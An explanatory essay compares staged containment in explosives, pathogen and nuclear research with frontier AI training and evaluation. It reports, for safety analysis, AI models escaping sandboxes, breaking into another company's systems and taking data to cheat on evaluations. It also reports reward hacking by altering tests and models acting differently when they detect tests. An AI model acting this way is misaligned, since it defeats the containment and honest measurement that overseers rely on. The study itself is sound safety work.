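# Staged containment in hazardous-materials research and its use for frontier AI experiments

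## Background: hazardous experiments in laboratories and in AI companies

In staged containment, researchers start a dangerous experiment small, enlarge it in planned steps, limit the amount of hazard present at any one time and build barriers to match the danger. Laboratories that handle explosives, propellants and pathogens developed these habits over decades, partly by learning from accidents. Companies that develop frontier models, the artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, now seem to face a similar problem. They often learn what a model can do only by building and testing it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington policy institute CSIS, recounts an incident that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed in July 2026, in which models in an internal security test got out of their isolated environment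 and broke into another company's systems. How much AI developers can borrow from the laboratories depends on how similar the hazards are.

### Explosives and propellants

Energetic materials release a lot of energy quickly when they react. The main examples are explosives and propellants, which differ mostly in their use. A propellant pushes a projectile or a rocket, or generates gas to drive machinery, so it should burn fast but steadily. A high explosive is used for its sudden blast.

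This difference comes from two kinds of reaction, which the US Department of Energy's *Explosives Safety* (2025) defines by their speed. A deflagration is a form of rapid burning that travels along the surface of the material more slowly than sound and sustains itself with its own heat. A detonation travels through the material faster than sound and drives a shock wave into its surroundings. One high explosive detonates at 8.8 kilometres per second and releases 5.0 megajoules per kilogram (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2022). It is dangerous because it releases this energy quickly; burning a kilogram of ordinary sugar releases 16.5 megajoules, more than three times as much.

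The same material can deflagrate under some conditions and detonate under others. Confining a deflagration raises its pressure, temperature and reaction rate, and may turn it into a detonation. Heat can also start a runaway reaction without any flame. Above what the Department of Energy calls the critical temperature, an explosive generates heat faster than it can lose it. That temperature depends on the mass and shape of the piece and on its surroundings. A sample's chemistry is therefore not enough to predict how a larger or more tightly enclosed piece will behave.

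Scientists still poorly understand the detailed reactions behind detonation, deflagration and slow ageing, according to *Explosives Decomposition Chemistry*, a project page of the US standards agency NIST. Chemists keep making new materials because they want explosives that are safer to handle, more powerful, cheaper, or free of ingredients from unfriendly countries. According to *Sparking success* (Gibson, 2024), explosives chemists at Los Alamos begin by hitting pea-sized amounts of powder with a hammer and setting them alight to see how the material responds to impact and heat. They also test its response to friction and static electricity. *Safety Hazards in the Energetics Laboratory* (Taylor, 2019) cites British tests in which even 0.3 grams of an explosive paste could cause significant injury at close range when something around it could break into fragments.

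Larger tests can still surprise experienced researchers. Gibson (2025), in *Built to blast*, followed a Los Alamos team as it prepared to fire an explosive charge inside a steel container. The team leader, Matt Holmes, expected the case to crack into pieces without much force, but it exploded violently. The team ran the test to find where an accident turns dangerous, and it would have learned less if his prediction had been correct.

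### High-containment laboratories

High-containment laboratories are built and run to keep dangerous pathogens from infecting staff or escaping. They usually operate at biosafety level 3 or 4, the top two levels of a four-level scale. GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), a comparison by the US Congress's audit office, reports that nineteen countries and Taiwan have level 4 laboratories. Biosafety measures guard against accidental exposure and release, while biosecurity measures guard against theft and misuse.

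Researchers need live pathogens to learn how diseases spread and to develop vaccines and treatments. They also need them because earlier research can't cover pathogens that are new or have since changed. GAO notes that scientists may know little about whether a newly discovered pathogen causes disease in people, and that a seemingly harmless one may acquire dangerous traits through evolution or deliberate changes. Influenza viruses change continually as they copy themselves, which is one reason people catch flu more than once.

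Some experiments deliberately increase a hazard. In gain-of-function research, scientists alter an organism's genes to create or strengthen a trait, such as the ability to infect a new host, in the hope of recognising the same change if it arises in nature. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reviewed the part of this work that could make pathogens more dangerous to people. It found that such research has advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect and spread, but that there is no broad agreement on how far it has led directly to vaccines or treatments. It also found broad consensus that the work can pose safety and security risks, because an enhanced pathogen that got out could cause disease that nobody could control.

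### How developers build and test a frontier model

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a web of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength. Training adjusts these strengths, called weights. Engineers do not write the rules by which the model answers questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. It also reports that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood.

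Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns patterns from a very large amount of text and other data. Post-training then makes it a useful assistant. Much of this stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights towards behaviour that scores well. RL is prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend, such as altering a test instead of fixing the program under test. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains in capability came mostly from larger models and more data, but recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use. A model's size is therefore a less reliable guide to its capabilities for safety planning.

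During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model that they can return to later. The AI company Anthropic calls them snapshots in the *System Card* (2026) it published when it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic tests several snapshots during training and bases its risk judgement on the final candidate and the trend leading up to it.

Many of these tests involve agents, which are models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools, for example to run code or browse the web. Developers usually run an agent in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it. This isolation is in tension with the purpose of the tests, because a test of hacking skill or long software tasks is informative only if the agent has working tools and something realistic to use them on.

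Tests of this sort, which developers call evaluations, can measure different things. CSIS distinguishes dangerous capability, meaning what a model can do or help someone do, from misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what developers and users intended. The two can occur separately, since an obedient model can give a criminal effective help and a misaligned one may be too weak to do much damage.

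Developers often remove a model's safeguards to measure its maximum capability. A released model refuses many harmful requests, so a low score on a test of weapons knowledge may mean that the model lacks the knowledge or only that it refused to answer. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, refusals lowered the results of several biological and chemical tests, including exercises in which experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. The company therefore took several scores from a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards. Even that version occasionally refused, and it came from an earlier point in training than the released model, though Anthropic considered it representative. Its scores are therefore closer to the maximum than the released model's would be, but they are not guaranteed to be the maximum.

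Safeguards are partly separate from the model they protect. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Fable, the public one, has strong protections in cybersecurity and biology, and approved organisations can apply for Mythos. A developer that wants to know what could happen if the protections failed has to study the model without them.

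### Three kinds of capability experiment

A capability experiment means training or testing a model partly to find out what it can do. The term covers work with rather different risks.

When developers train a more capable model, the hazard may not exist at the start. It grows during the run, and nobody knows in advance exactly which abilities will appear or when. The closest laboratory counterpart is making a new energetic material whose properties the chemist can only estimate.

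Testing a finished model with its safeguards off is meant to measure a hazard that already exists. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes such a test, in which a version with reduced safety training planned and ran a simulated covert influence campaign. In that test, it was more capable than the older Claude Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. The risk in this kind of test comes more from what the unprotected model can access during the test than from how its weights might change.

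Researchers also deliberately give models harmful traits to study those traits. For example, they might train a model to deceive and then check whether their detection methods catch it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with "adversarially-designed training processes" to support its claim that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is somewhat unlikely in the company's models. Such experiments resemble gain-of-function research in that the experimenters create something worse than they started with because they expect to learn from it. The danger depends heavily on how capable the model is.

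### Four conditions behind laboratory practice

Laboratory safety practice often relies on four conditions: researchers can measure the amount of hazard, the hazard does not copy itself, it does not search for a way out, and people can survive a failure and study it. This list is a framework for comparing hazards and does not come from any safety standard. Each condition can be partly met, and a practice that relies on one may still work well where another is not met.

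| Condition | Explosives | Pathogens | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers can measure the hazard | Usually, by weight and blast effect | In part; a small amount can grow | In part; some tests find no upper limit |
| It does not copy itself | Holds | Does not hold | People and software can copy a model easily |
| It does not search for a way out | Holds | Pathogens evolve but do not plan | Agents can plan and try alternatives |
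| People can survive a failure and study it | Usually, with distance and shelter | Depends on how the pathogen spreads | Varies with what the agent reaches |

Setting a limit on a hazard requires measuring it first. Explosives engineers can weigh a charge and express its blast as the weight of TNT that would have the same effect. The Department of Energy uses tables that relate the quantity of explosive to separation distance, but warns that these distances do not provide absolute safety. The quantity of a pathogen in a vial is a less useful measure of its danger, so laboratories look instead at properties such as how it spreads and whether a treatment exists.

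Tests of an AI model can be too easy to show the upper limit of its capabilities. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks before release, hoping to establish an upper bound quickly. The tasks did not establish one, and METR said it would need more hard tasks to do so from testing alone. It instead judged from the wider evidence that the model was likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In September, after testing the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 and receiving some information from Anthropic, METR (2026) reached a similarly hedged view of that model, which it published in November. Such judgements are useful but much less precise than weighing a material on a balance.

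Weighing a charge also doesn't change its weight, whereas models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and can act differently when they do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, an automated judge scored 43% of transcripts as cases where the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema objects that neither figure shows how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction, so a reader cannot correct the results for it.

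Limiting the starting amount of a hazard also limits the possible harm, unless the hazard can copy itself or be copied. The size of an explosive charge limits the energy it can release, but one infected person can start an epidemic. An AI model's weights are a computer file, so anyone who has the file can run as many copies as their hardware allows. A developer that publishes the weights cannot recall them. A virus copies itself in any suitable host, whereas copying a model normally requires a person or program with access to the weights. An AI agent without that access may be unable to copy the model, which is one reason why the security of the weights counts as a form of containment.

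The condition about searching for a way out is easy to overlook because explosives don't search. A blast will break through a weak wall, but engineers can calculate the load on the wall beforehand. Pathogens are harder to contain because copying produces variants and natural selection favours those that spread, though it has no foresight. An AI agent can examine its surroundings, try a route, notice that it failed and try another. During outside testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox to read files beyond it, an incident that Anthropic rated as low in severity. The OpenAI break-in went much further, and according to CSIS the models took information that helped them cheat on their evaluation. An agent can breach containment without having escape as its goal, simply because something useful for its task is on the other side.

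People can learn from a failure only if someone survives it and the evidence is preserved. The violent Los Alamos test met both conditions. As Gibson describes, the blast threw aside the concrete blocks around the charge and flipped their heavy steel roof. But the team was in a bunker, and cameras behind portholes could record the event at more than 300,000 frames a second. Holmes planned to start cleaning up the next day and then set up another test.

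This is possible with pathogens only within limits. During a natural outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in Hong Kong in 1997, the authorities stopped further spread by culling all the poultry in the markets and farms. This worked because the virus was passing from birds to people, with no evidence of spread between people, as GAO explains. Culling poultry would not stop a pathogen that spread readily from person to person. Such a pathogen could cause an irreversible failure, one whose harm nobody can undo by stopping, repairing or repeating the experiment.

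A checkpoint lets AI developers restore an earlier version of a model, but it can't recover a stolen secret or repair a damaged system elsewhere. Anthropic assesses reversible and irreversible threats from internal use of its models as separate claims, which suggests that it does not expect the same defences to cover both. After the OpenAI intrusion, Hugging Face, whose systems the models had entered, used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours. Its investigators had logs to work from, and the company was still operating. An agent that could erase its traces, or keep running on machines its developers did not control, could leave investigators with much less to work with.

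## Small tests before large ones in propellant, explosives and nuclear work

In staged scale-up, researchers may enlarge an experiment only if the results of the previous stage allow it. Stages are usually separated by a hold point, where work stops until people with the authority to refuse the next stage have reviewed specified evidence. The method depends on small experiments giving accurate information about larger ones. They often do for explosives and propellants, but they can fail to in well-understood ways, at least one of which has killed people.

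### From milligrams to a full-scale firing

Work on a new explosive starts with a few milligrams. The Department of Energy treats up to 1 milligram of a primary explosive (the very sensitive kind that sets off other charges) or 10 milligrams of a less sensitive secondary explosive as too little to detonate in an accident. It exempts these amounts from several of its rules. Work with larger amounts proceeds in phases, each with a quantity limit. Every site that develops explosives must have a committee whose members have considerable experience of handling and testing them. The committee sets the pass mark for each test and must approve the results of one phase before the next begins, so each phase ends at a hold point.

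Chemists first test how a material responds to impact, friction, static electricity and heat. In the heat tests, they warm a small sample and watch for gas, weight loss or signs that it is heating itself. The other tests imitate ordinary mishaps, such as someone knocking a container, scraping out a bowl or carrying static on their clothes. A pass means the material probably won't react to a knock or spark of the strength tested, but the tests don't measure how violently a kilogram would react if something else set it off. Until a material has passed, workers should process it by remote control where they can.

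The department's guidelines run roughly as follows:

| Stage | Most material in process at once | Evidence the committee wants | What a pass can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | 2 grams | Stability of the new ingredients when warmed with the others | Ingredients that react with each other |
| Phase I | 10 grams | Impact, friction, spark and heat tests | A material too sensitive to work with by hand |
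| Phase II | 500 grams | Behaviour when heated; contact with other materials in the device | Trouble from hot pressing or from neighbouring parts |
| Phase III | Set by the committee | Machining, drop and skid tests | Ignition in foreseeable accidents with large pieces |

Test results carry over from one phase to the next only if the material stays the same. In Phase II, chemists should therefore make it by methods similar to those they will use for larger batches. If they change the method, or alter the composition by more than the committee allowed, they should repeat the sensitivity tests. The composition should be fixed by Phase III. The committee can waive a test when comparable data exist elsewhere, or allow more than 500 grams in Phase II when a test requires it.

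American transport law requires similar tests. J. J. Keller's *Acceptance criteria for new explosives* (2024) sets out the federal rule, under which a new explosive substance must normally undergo impact, friction, heat and small-scale burning tests. A substance that fails any of them cannot be transported.

Propellant chemists also ran small tests before large ones. In *Ignition!* (1972), a history of liquid rocket propellants, the American chemist John D. Clark describes early trials of fuels that were supposed to catch fire on contact with an oxidiser. Chemists tried them with a dropper and a small beaker before putting them in a rocket motor. The beaker test was good at eliminating fuel-oxidiser pairs that were slow to ignite, which would collect in a motor before they lit and then explode. It couldn't show whether a fast pair would burn smoothly in a motor.

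People still need protection during the smallest tests. Taylor points out that the standard tests for protective gloves measure resistance to cuts and punctures in ways that don't represent a small explosion. Quantity limits protect people only if someone enforces them, as a 2010 explosion at Texas Tech University showed.

At the other end of the sequence, test teams plan for the charge to detonate. The Department of Energy requires them to base their hazard analysis on the worst accident they consider credible. When the test equipment is new or will come under unusual strain, they should first load it to at least 125% of its rating, then do a dry run with mock material in place of the explosive. If a part fails, the team must confirm through further checks that it has removed the cause before running live tests. Just before firing, the team accounts for everyone on site and looks over the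 danger zone. These precautions don't depend on a correct forecast, so the Los Alamos team that Gibson followed was safe in its bunker when the forecast was wrong.

The Department of Energy's *DOE M 440.1-1A* (2006), an older version of its safety manual, reports no explosives-related deaths in the department since 1978, when it drew up its first manual and formed an expert safety committee. The department also used shields, distance and remote handling during those years, so the figure can't show how much staging contributed.

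### Why a large mass can overheat when a small one does not

Many energetic materials decompose slowly all the time, giving off a little heat. This heat escapes easily from a small sample but less easily from a larger one, because the material produces heat throughout its volume and loses it only through its surface. Volume grows faster than surface area, so doubling the radius of a sphere gives it eight times the volume but only four times the surface area.

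A simple balance shows where this becomes dangerous. Take a sphere of radius r whose material produces heat at a rate q per unit of volume. The whole sphere then produces

q × (4/3)πr³.

Suppose the sphere may safely become ΔT degrees warmer than its surroundings, and that each unit of its surface loses heat at a rate h for every degree of difference. The number h is the heat-transfer coefficient. At the permitted limit, the sphere loses

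h × 4πr² × ΔT.

Setting the two expressions equal and cancelling the common terms gives the critical radius:

r = 3hΔT ÷ q.

The critical radius of a self-heating sphere is three times the heat-transfer coefficient, times the permitted temperature rise, divided by the heat output per unit volume. A smaller sphere settles below the temperature limit, but a larger one still produces more heat than it loses when it reaches the limit, so it keeps warming.

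These numbers are invented. Let h be 5 watts per square metre per degree, ΔT be 10 degrees, and q be 500 watts per cubic metre. The critical radius is then 3 × 5 × 10 ÷ 500, or 0.3 metres. A sphere with a tenth of that radius holds a thousandth of the material and warms by no more than about 1 degree. A chemist who tested the small sphere could easily attribute that to a warm room.

Real materials overheat more easily than the formula suggests. The formula assumes the sphere has a uniform temperature, but the centre of a real one is hotter than its surface. Heat output also rises with temperature. If it doubled with every 10 degrees, for example, no sphere could settle at more than about 14 degrees above its surroundings, because beyond that point each extra degree would increase heat production more than heat loss. The chemistry therefore limits the temperature rise that engineers can permit.

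The Department of Energy treats any significant change in shape or increase in mass as a new system when it sets heating limits. Estimates of the critical temperature, at which self-heating becomes uncontrollable, are commonly uncertain by 10 to 25 °C. Analysts have to use a figure from the low end of the range, and work with people present should normally stay at least 10 °C below that figure.

Some small tests make a material seem safer than it is. In one common method, a chemist heats a tiny sample at a steady rate and notes the temperature at which it begins to give off heat. That temperature is always considerably higher than the critical temperature, and faster heating usually raises it further. The department forbids its sites to set heating limits by this method alone.

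### The explosion at T2 Laboratories

T2 Laboratories, a small chemical manufacturer in Jacksonville, Florida, mainly made a petrol additive, and the first step in making it gave off heat. One of the two owners ran about 110 test batches in a one-litre reactor in 2000 and 2001, according to *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), a report by the Chemical Safety Board, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents. The company then built a production line around a second-hand reactor of 2,450 gallons (about 9,300 litres). The board describes no pilot plant between the two. If the two vessels had the same shape, the larger one would have about one twenty-first as much surface per litre through which to lose heat.

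The laboratory reactor had needed occasional heating and no cooling. The first production batch, in January 2004, heated up unexpectedly, and T2 added cooling to that step. The reaction ran away in the fifth batch, and the tenth also became hotter than expected. T2 changed the recipe in each of the first ten batches and never repeated a recipe to isolate the problem. After the eleventh batch, one of the owners wrote to investors that the plant had started up successfully. In July 2005, T2 increased the batch size by a third, starting with batch 42. The board found no record of new chemical or process analysis for the change.

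On 19 December 2007, while T2 was making its 175th batch, the operator reported a cooling problem. About ten minutes later the reactor burst and its contents exploded with the force of about 1,400 pounds (635 kilograms) of TNT. The explosion killed four employees, one of them a co-owner, and injured 32 other people, 28 of whom were working at businesses nearby.

The board concluded that the cooling had most likely failed. The intended reaction then heated the mixture above about 199 °C, where a second, more energetic reaction began and destroyed the plant. The owner who did the laboratory work said his tests had never gone above 193 °C, and the board thought neither owner was likely to have known about the second reaction.

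The board's investigators found the second reaction in a small apparatus, so the size of the laboratory reactor was only part of the problem. They put T2's recipe in sealed test cells and let it heat up without enough cooling, and the reaction burst the cells. A small test can reveal a large-scale danger if it reproduces the conditions of a failure. T2 instead designed its tests to establish the chemistry and find the best yield.

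T2 also missed several chances to stop. A design consultant had identified the need for a hazard and operability study, a systematic review of how each part of a process might go wrong, but the board found no evidence that the company did one. The pressure relief system was suitable only for normal operation. The board thinks it would probably have vented the reactor before the second reaction started if T2 had set it to open at 75 pounds per square inch instead of 400. Most of the 174 earlier batches showed only how the process behaved while the cooling worked.

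For pilot-scale production of explosives, the Department of Energy recommends coolant-flow alarms where cooling is critical, and an emergency system that automatically cools or empties the reactor. At T2, a single faulty valve could disable the cooling, and the operator had no backup water supply immediately available. AIHA's *CSB* (2026), a news item from a workplace-health association, reports the board's finding that a similar runaway reaction, in a vessel of food colouring, killed two workers in Kentucky in 2024. The vessel's pressure relief was inadequate, as it had been at T2.

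### Critical diameter and the SOPHY tests

Detonation can be harder to foresee than self-heating, which leaves a trace in small samples even if chemists overlook it. When a detonation travels along a cylinder of explosive, the reaction just behind the shock wave supplies the energy that keeps the wave going, while the material expands sideways and carries energy away. In a narrow cylinder, this loss is too great and the detonation dies out. The critical diameter is the width below which a charge will not sustain a steady detonation.

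A small increase in sample size can abruptly change a test's result. In *Comparison of Shock Stimuli from Current Hazard Classification Testing and Potential Threats*, Braithwaite, Hatch and Wardle describe firing explosive charges against cylinders of a modern rocket propellant, each standing on a steel plate. The plate had some damage but no hole with a cylinder 2 inches (5.1 centimetres) across, and a clean hole with one 2.25 inches across.

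The US Navy faced this problem in the late 1950s, while preparing to launch large solid-fuel Polaris missiles from submarines. *Tests to study the detonability of solid rocket propellants* recounts that small confined samples of this type of propellant did not detonate even with a high-explosive charge directly against them. Navy scientists doubted that the result held for a whole motor, which might be wider than the critical diameter. In 1958 and 1959 they set off 730 pounds of high explosive against about 2,000 pounds of propellant. The propellant contributed to the blast but did not detonate, and the tests could not show what size would.

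In the 1960s an Air Force programme, Project SOPHY, ran much larger tests. Its researchers mixed a high explosive into the propellant, which reduced the critical diameter to sizes that were easier to test. The critical diameter ranged from about 2 inches with the most added explosive to 48 inches with the least. *Project SOPHY* (Elwell, Irwin and Vail, 1967) also lists two tests of plain propellant, in which a cylinder 60 inches (1.5 metres) across did not detonate and one 72 inches (1.8 metres) across did.

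The project also tried to predict these results. One formula fitted the mixtures with more added explosive quite well. For mixtures with less, it predicted critical diameters that were too large, and for plain propellant it predicted an infinite one. Anyone relying on it would have concluded that plain propellant could not detonate at any size. Irwin suggested that flaws and voids inside the propellant might start the reaction as the added particles did, and a formula that allowed for them fitted the data much better.

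Another forecast erred in the same unsafe direction. Reaugh, Lee and colleagues (1998) note in *Reduced Yield Detonation Characteristics in Large Failure Diameter Materials* that a theoretical analysis made before the SOPHY tests put the critical diameter at about ten times the value measured later.

They also give a reason to doubt the 72-inch result itself. In charges this wide, the shock wave takes so long to settle that a test may end before anyone can tell a steady detonation from a dying one. In their computer model, reactions died out in cylinders up to 2 metres across, but a detonation kept going in a cylinder 2.5 metres across. If the model is right, the true threshold is higher than SOPHY found. Even without a steady detonation, though, smaller charges can still produce a very large explosion. In later firings of similar propellants, in cylinders 0.4 to 1.5 metres across, the blast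 corresponded to about half the full explosive yield for the narrowest and all of it for the widest.

The choice of measurement also affects which propellants look more sensitive. When Braithwaite and colleagues reanalysed the SOPHY data, they found that propellants with more added explosive seemed to need a higher shock pressure to detonate, which made them look less sensitive. Later work had found the opposite. The conflict disappeared when they calculated the impulse, which accounts for both the size and duration of the pressure. By that measure, the propellants with more explosive were easier to detonate.

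Testing at full size would avoid much of this uncertainty, but it is expensive. Under the US military's rules for classifying large rocket motors, a full-diameter shock test for a 24-inch motor needs a cylinder 96 inches long that weighs more than 2,500 pounds. Developers can instead measure the critical diameter and then test the propellant at one and a half times that width. This is a sensible compromise because the test charge is deliberately made wide enough to sustain a detonation. But developers must first find the critical diameter, which for SOPHY's plain propellant took a charge about six feet wide.

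### Approaching nuclear criticality

Nuclear experimenters also work close to a sharp threshold, but they have a good way to tell when they are approaching it. In materials such as plutonium, a neutron can split an atom, which releases more neutrons that may split other atoms. Physicists use k for the average number of neutrons in one generation per neutron in the previous generation. When k is below 1, the chain reaction dies away unless an outside source keeps supplying neutrons. When k is exactly 1, the reaction sustains itself and the assembly is critical. When k is above 1, the reaction grows.

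An assembly that is still below critical multiplies the neutrons it receives from a source. *Subcritical Multiplication Factor*, a page of reactor training material, works through a source that supplies 100 neutrons per generation when k is 0.6. The first 100 lead to 60 in the next generation, then 36, then 22, while the source keeps adding new ones. The total settles at 250. The multiplication, M, is therefore 2.5, and in general

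M = 1 ÷ (1 − k).

As k approaches 1, M increases faster and faster, without limit. In an example from *Subcritical Multiplication*, raising k from 0.9901 to 0.9950 roughly doubles a neutron detector's reading, from 42 counts a second to 83.

Experimenters plot 1/M because it falls to zero when the assembly becomes critical, whereas M rises towards infinity, which is hard to extrapolate on a graph. The Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993) explains that they can do this without knowing the strength of the source, by dividing the count rate at the start by the current count rate.

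In a hypothetical example, a team adds blocks of nuclear material to an assembly, measures after each addition, and extends a straight line through the last two measurements to find where it reaches zero.

| Blocks in place | Counts per second | 1/M | Forecast number of blocks for criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.00 | None yet |
| 4 | 125 | 0.80 | 20 |
| 8 | 167 | 0.60 | 20 |
| 12 | 278 | 0.36 | 18 |

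Suppose the team never adds more than half of the blocks forecast to remain before the critical point. With 8 blocks in place and the critical point forecast at 20, it may add up to 6, and it adds 4. A new measurement with 12 in place lowers the forecast to 18, so the team may now add no more than 3. If it had trusted the earlier forecast and gone straight to 19 blocks, it would have passed the critical point while believing it had one block to spare.

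It is normal for the forecast to move like this. *Fundamental-mode sources in approach-to-critical experiments* notes that the plot is usually a curve, although in theory it should be straight. If the curve flattens as material is added, a straight-line forecast underestimates how much material is needed to reach criticality, which is a safe error. If the curve steepens, as in the example, the forecast overestimates the amount. The method still works as long as each step is small enough to leave room for this error and the team measures again before the next one.

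On 21 May 1946, Louis Slotin, a Los Alamos physicist experienced in this kind of work, was showing colleagues a plutonium core set between two hollow half-spheres of beryllium. Beryllium reflects escaping neutrons back into the core, so the assembly came closer to criticality as Slotin lowered the upper half. He was holding the gap open with a screwdriver blade instead of using spacers. The screwdriver slipped and the upper half dropped into place. Slotin knocked it away almost at once, but the burst of radiation was already over, and he died nine days later. Harry Daghlian, another Los Alamos physicist, had died after an accident with the same core in 1945, when a neutron-reflecting brick slipped from his hand onto it.

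Neutron counters were running during Slotin's demonstration, but they could warn him only while he moved the shell in steps that were small compared with the remaining gap. He relied on his grip alone to keep the steps that small. An ordinary slip of the hand used up the whole safety margin much faster than a person can react. Los Alamos afterwards stopped assembling such experiments by hand and had its staff run them by remote control.

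### Three ways a hazard can grow with scale

These examples call for different kinds of caution. The easiest case is smooth scaling, in which the effect changes steadily with size. For instance, the energy stored in a charge is proportional to its mass, so engineers can use tests on small charges to choose the shielding for a somewhat larger one. A hold point here is mainly for catching mistakes, such as a batch with the wrong composition. Steps can be fairly large as long as nobody has reason to expect a new kind of reaction at larger sizes.

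Some thresholds have a precursor signal, a measurement that changes before the danger suddenly arrives and shows roughly how far away it is. Criticality is the clearest example. Self-heating can be another, if chemists measure the small temperature rise at each size and know how the heat output changes as the material warms. The signal is useful because a theory connects it to the threshold. Without the theory of chain reactions, a rise in the count rate from 100 to 278 would not suggest that six more blocks would be too many. The unexpected heat of T2's early batches was a signal of sorts, but T2 had no analysis that could derive a limit from it.

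A threshold is hardest to handle when no warning sign precedes it, and wide charges of rocket propellant come close to this case. Reaugh and colleagues report that most shock tests on smaller charges had shown no significant reaction while the shock was passing through. More such tests would have produced more passes without helping to predict the 72-inch result. With a hazard like this, small steps still limit the damage from whichever one goes wrong, but earlier results are little help in predicting the next. Explosives researchers therefore treat every larger charge as if it might detonate, and move people out of range before there is any evidence that they need to.

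Researchers can't always tell beforehand which of these cases applies. A run of uneventful tests is consistent with both smooth scaling and a hidden threshold just ahead. To tell the two apart, they need information from outside the run, such as an understanding of the mechanism or a test that deliberately goes past normal conditions. Anyone who hopes to raise an AI model's capability in safe steps faces the same difficulty.

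## Whether AI capability can be raised in measured steps

A frontier model can resemble any of these hazards, depending on what researchers measure. Models have usually improved smoothly at predicting text as developers used more computing power to train them, but their scores on particular tasks may stay near zero for a long time and then climb quickly. Safety planners most need to forecast dangerous behaviour, such as breaking out of a test environment, but researchers know least about how that behaviour grows.

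### Scaling laws for prediction loss

In pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, by assigning a probability to every possible token. The loss for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. The model's prediction loss is the average over text that was not in its training data. Researchers also report this as perplexity, which is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens.

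Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and colleagues showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls along a regular curve as developers increase the size of the model, the data and the computing power. A common later form of the curve is

L = E + A ÷ C^b.

Here L is the loss and C is the compute, meaning the number of calculations in the training run. E is the loss that would remain with any amount of compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers choose E, A and b to fit their small runs.

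In this invented example, a team has done three runs and wants to forecast a fourth.

| Compute, relative to the first run | Loss | Fall since the previous run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | None yet |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 (forecast) | 0.05 (forecast) |

With each tenfold increase in compute, the fall is half the previous one. If this continues, the remaining falls (0.05, 0.025 and so on) add up to 0.10, so the floor E is 0.50, A is 0.40 and b is about 0.30. If the large run's result were 0.60 or 0.52 instead of 0.55, something in it would differ from the small runs, and the team would have a reason to stop and find out what.

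Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it predicted the model's final loss from models that used at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that the prediction was accurate. Small training runs can therefore give information about the loss of much larger ones.

### The acceleration of 2026

The fitted numbers hold only for one combination of model design, data and training method, and developers keep changing that combination. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed that developers use them as a shared basis for safety standards. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined the figures for 13 models, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss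 fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Under the formula, steady growth in compute should produce smaller falls each year. A safety team that planned a review for every fall of 0.022 would have expected one review a year, but at the new rate it would need one about every seven weeks.

The cause of the bend is disputed. A pseudonymous forum user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI fixed long-standing problems with pretraining and applied two years of accumulated research at once. In that case the pace may not last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the bend could be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits that its code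 sample is small. If the bend is real, it would have disrupted a test schedule drawn up in 2025, whether it came from a one-off burst or a lasting change.

### From loss to scores on tasks

Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would not show what the model can do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) describes tasks, such as arithmetic, on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. The paper calls such abilities emergent and argues that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models.

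Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps often came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts as correct only if all of them are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will solve about 0.1% of the problems. At 80% per digit it solves about 11%, at 90% about 35%, and at 95% about 60%. The score seems to jump even though the skill improves steadily. More than 92% of the emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

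This reply makes some abilities look more like criticality, where a finer measurement gives warning. Such a measurement helps a safety team only if the team already knows which ability to watch and how to give partial credit for it. There is no agreed way to give partial credit for, say, running a complete cyberattack.

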